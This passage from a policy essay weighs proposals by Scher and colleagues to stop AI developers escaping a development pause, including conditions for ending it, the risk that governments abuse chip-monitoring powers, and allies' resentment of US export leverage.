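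Published conditions for ending a pause offer a compromise, because they allow it to end in response to new evidence but not a fall in investment. A developer that stays in the country could also help end the pause sooner by funding safety research. But the conditions have to be clear enough to apply. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a safety research field with a record of solving problems over several years, and an established consensus that its methods work. Companies and their critics could argue for years about whether either existed. Whoever made the decision would also need to consult experts, many of whom would work for the companies.

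### The case against closing the exits

All of these measures make it harder to escape a bad policy as well as a good one. When companies can leave, a government can learn from their departure that a rule costs more than it thought. A treaty that left them nowhere to go would remove that warning, and two governments with vetoes could keep a mistaken limit in place long after most experts had rejected it. But the warning is incomplete, because the government learns only that the rule is expensive for the company, not whether the danger it addresses is real.

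Limits on exit also give presidents and ministers more power. An official who decides which company may ship chips, or whether a foreign site breaks the rules, can use the same power to punish a company for something else. The US Defence Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk suggests that this worry is realistic. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but answer that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. This answer will satisfy readers who think superintelligence is close, but others will see new surveillance powers with little in return, and will care more about the safeguards that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow powers and more transparency.

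Allies may resent the measures too. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, welcomed the tax exemption as protection from "extraterritorial overreach", according to The Independent. European or Gulf governments could make the same complaint about an American law that forbade training in their data centres. In *The Chokepoint Trap*, Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan observe that the Trump administration warns allies against depending on China while looking for ways to exploit their dependence on the United States. Allies treated this way have reason to buy chips and cloud services elsewhere when they can. Washington could therefore lose some of its leverage each time it uses it to stop a developer from relocating.
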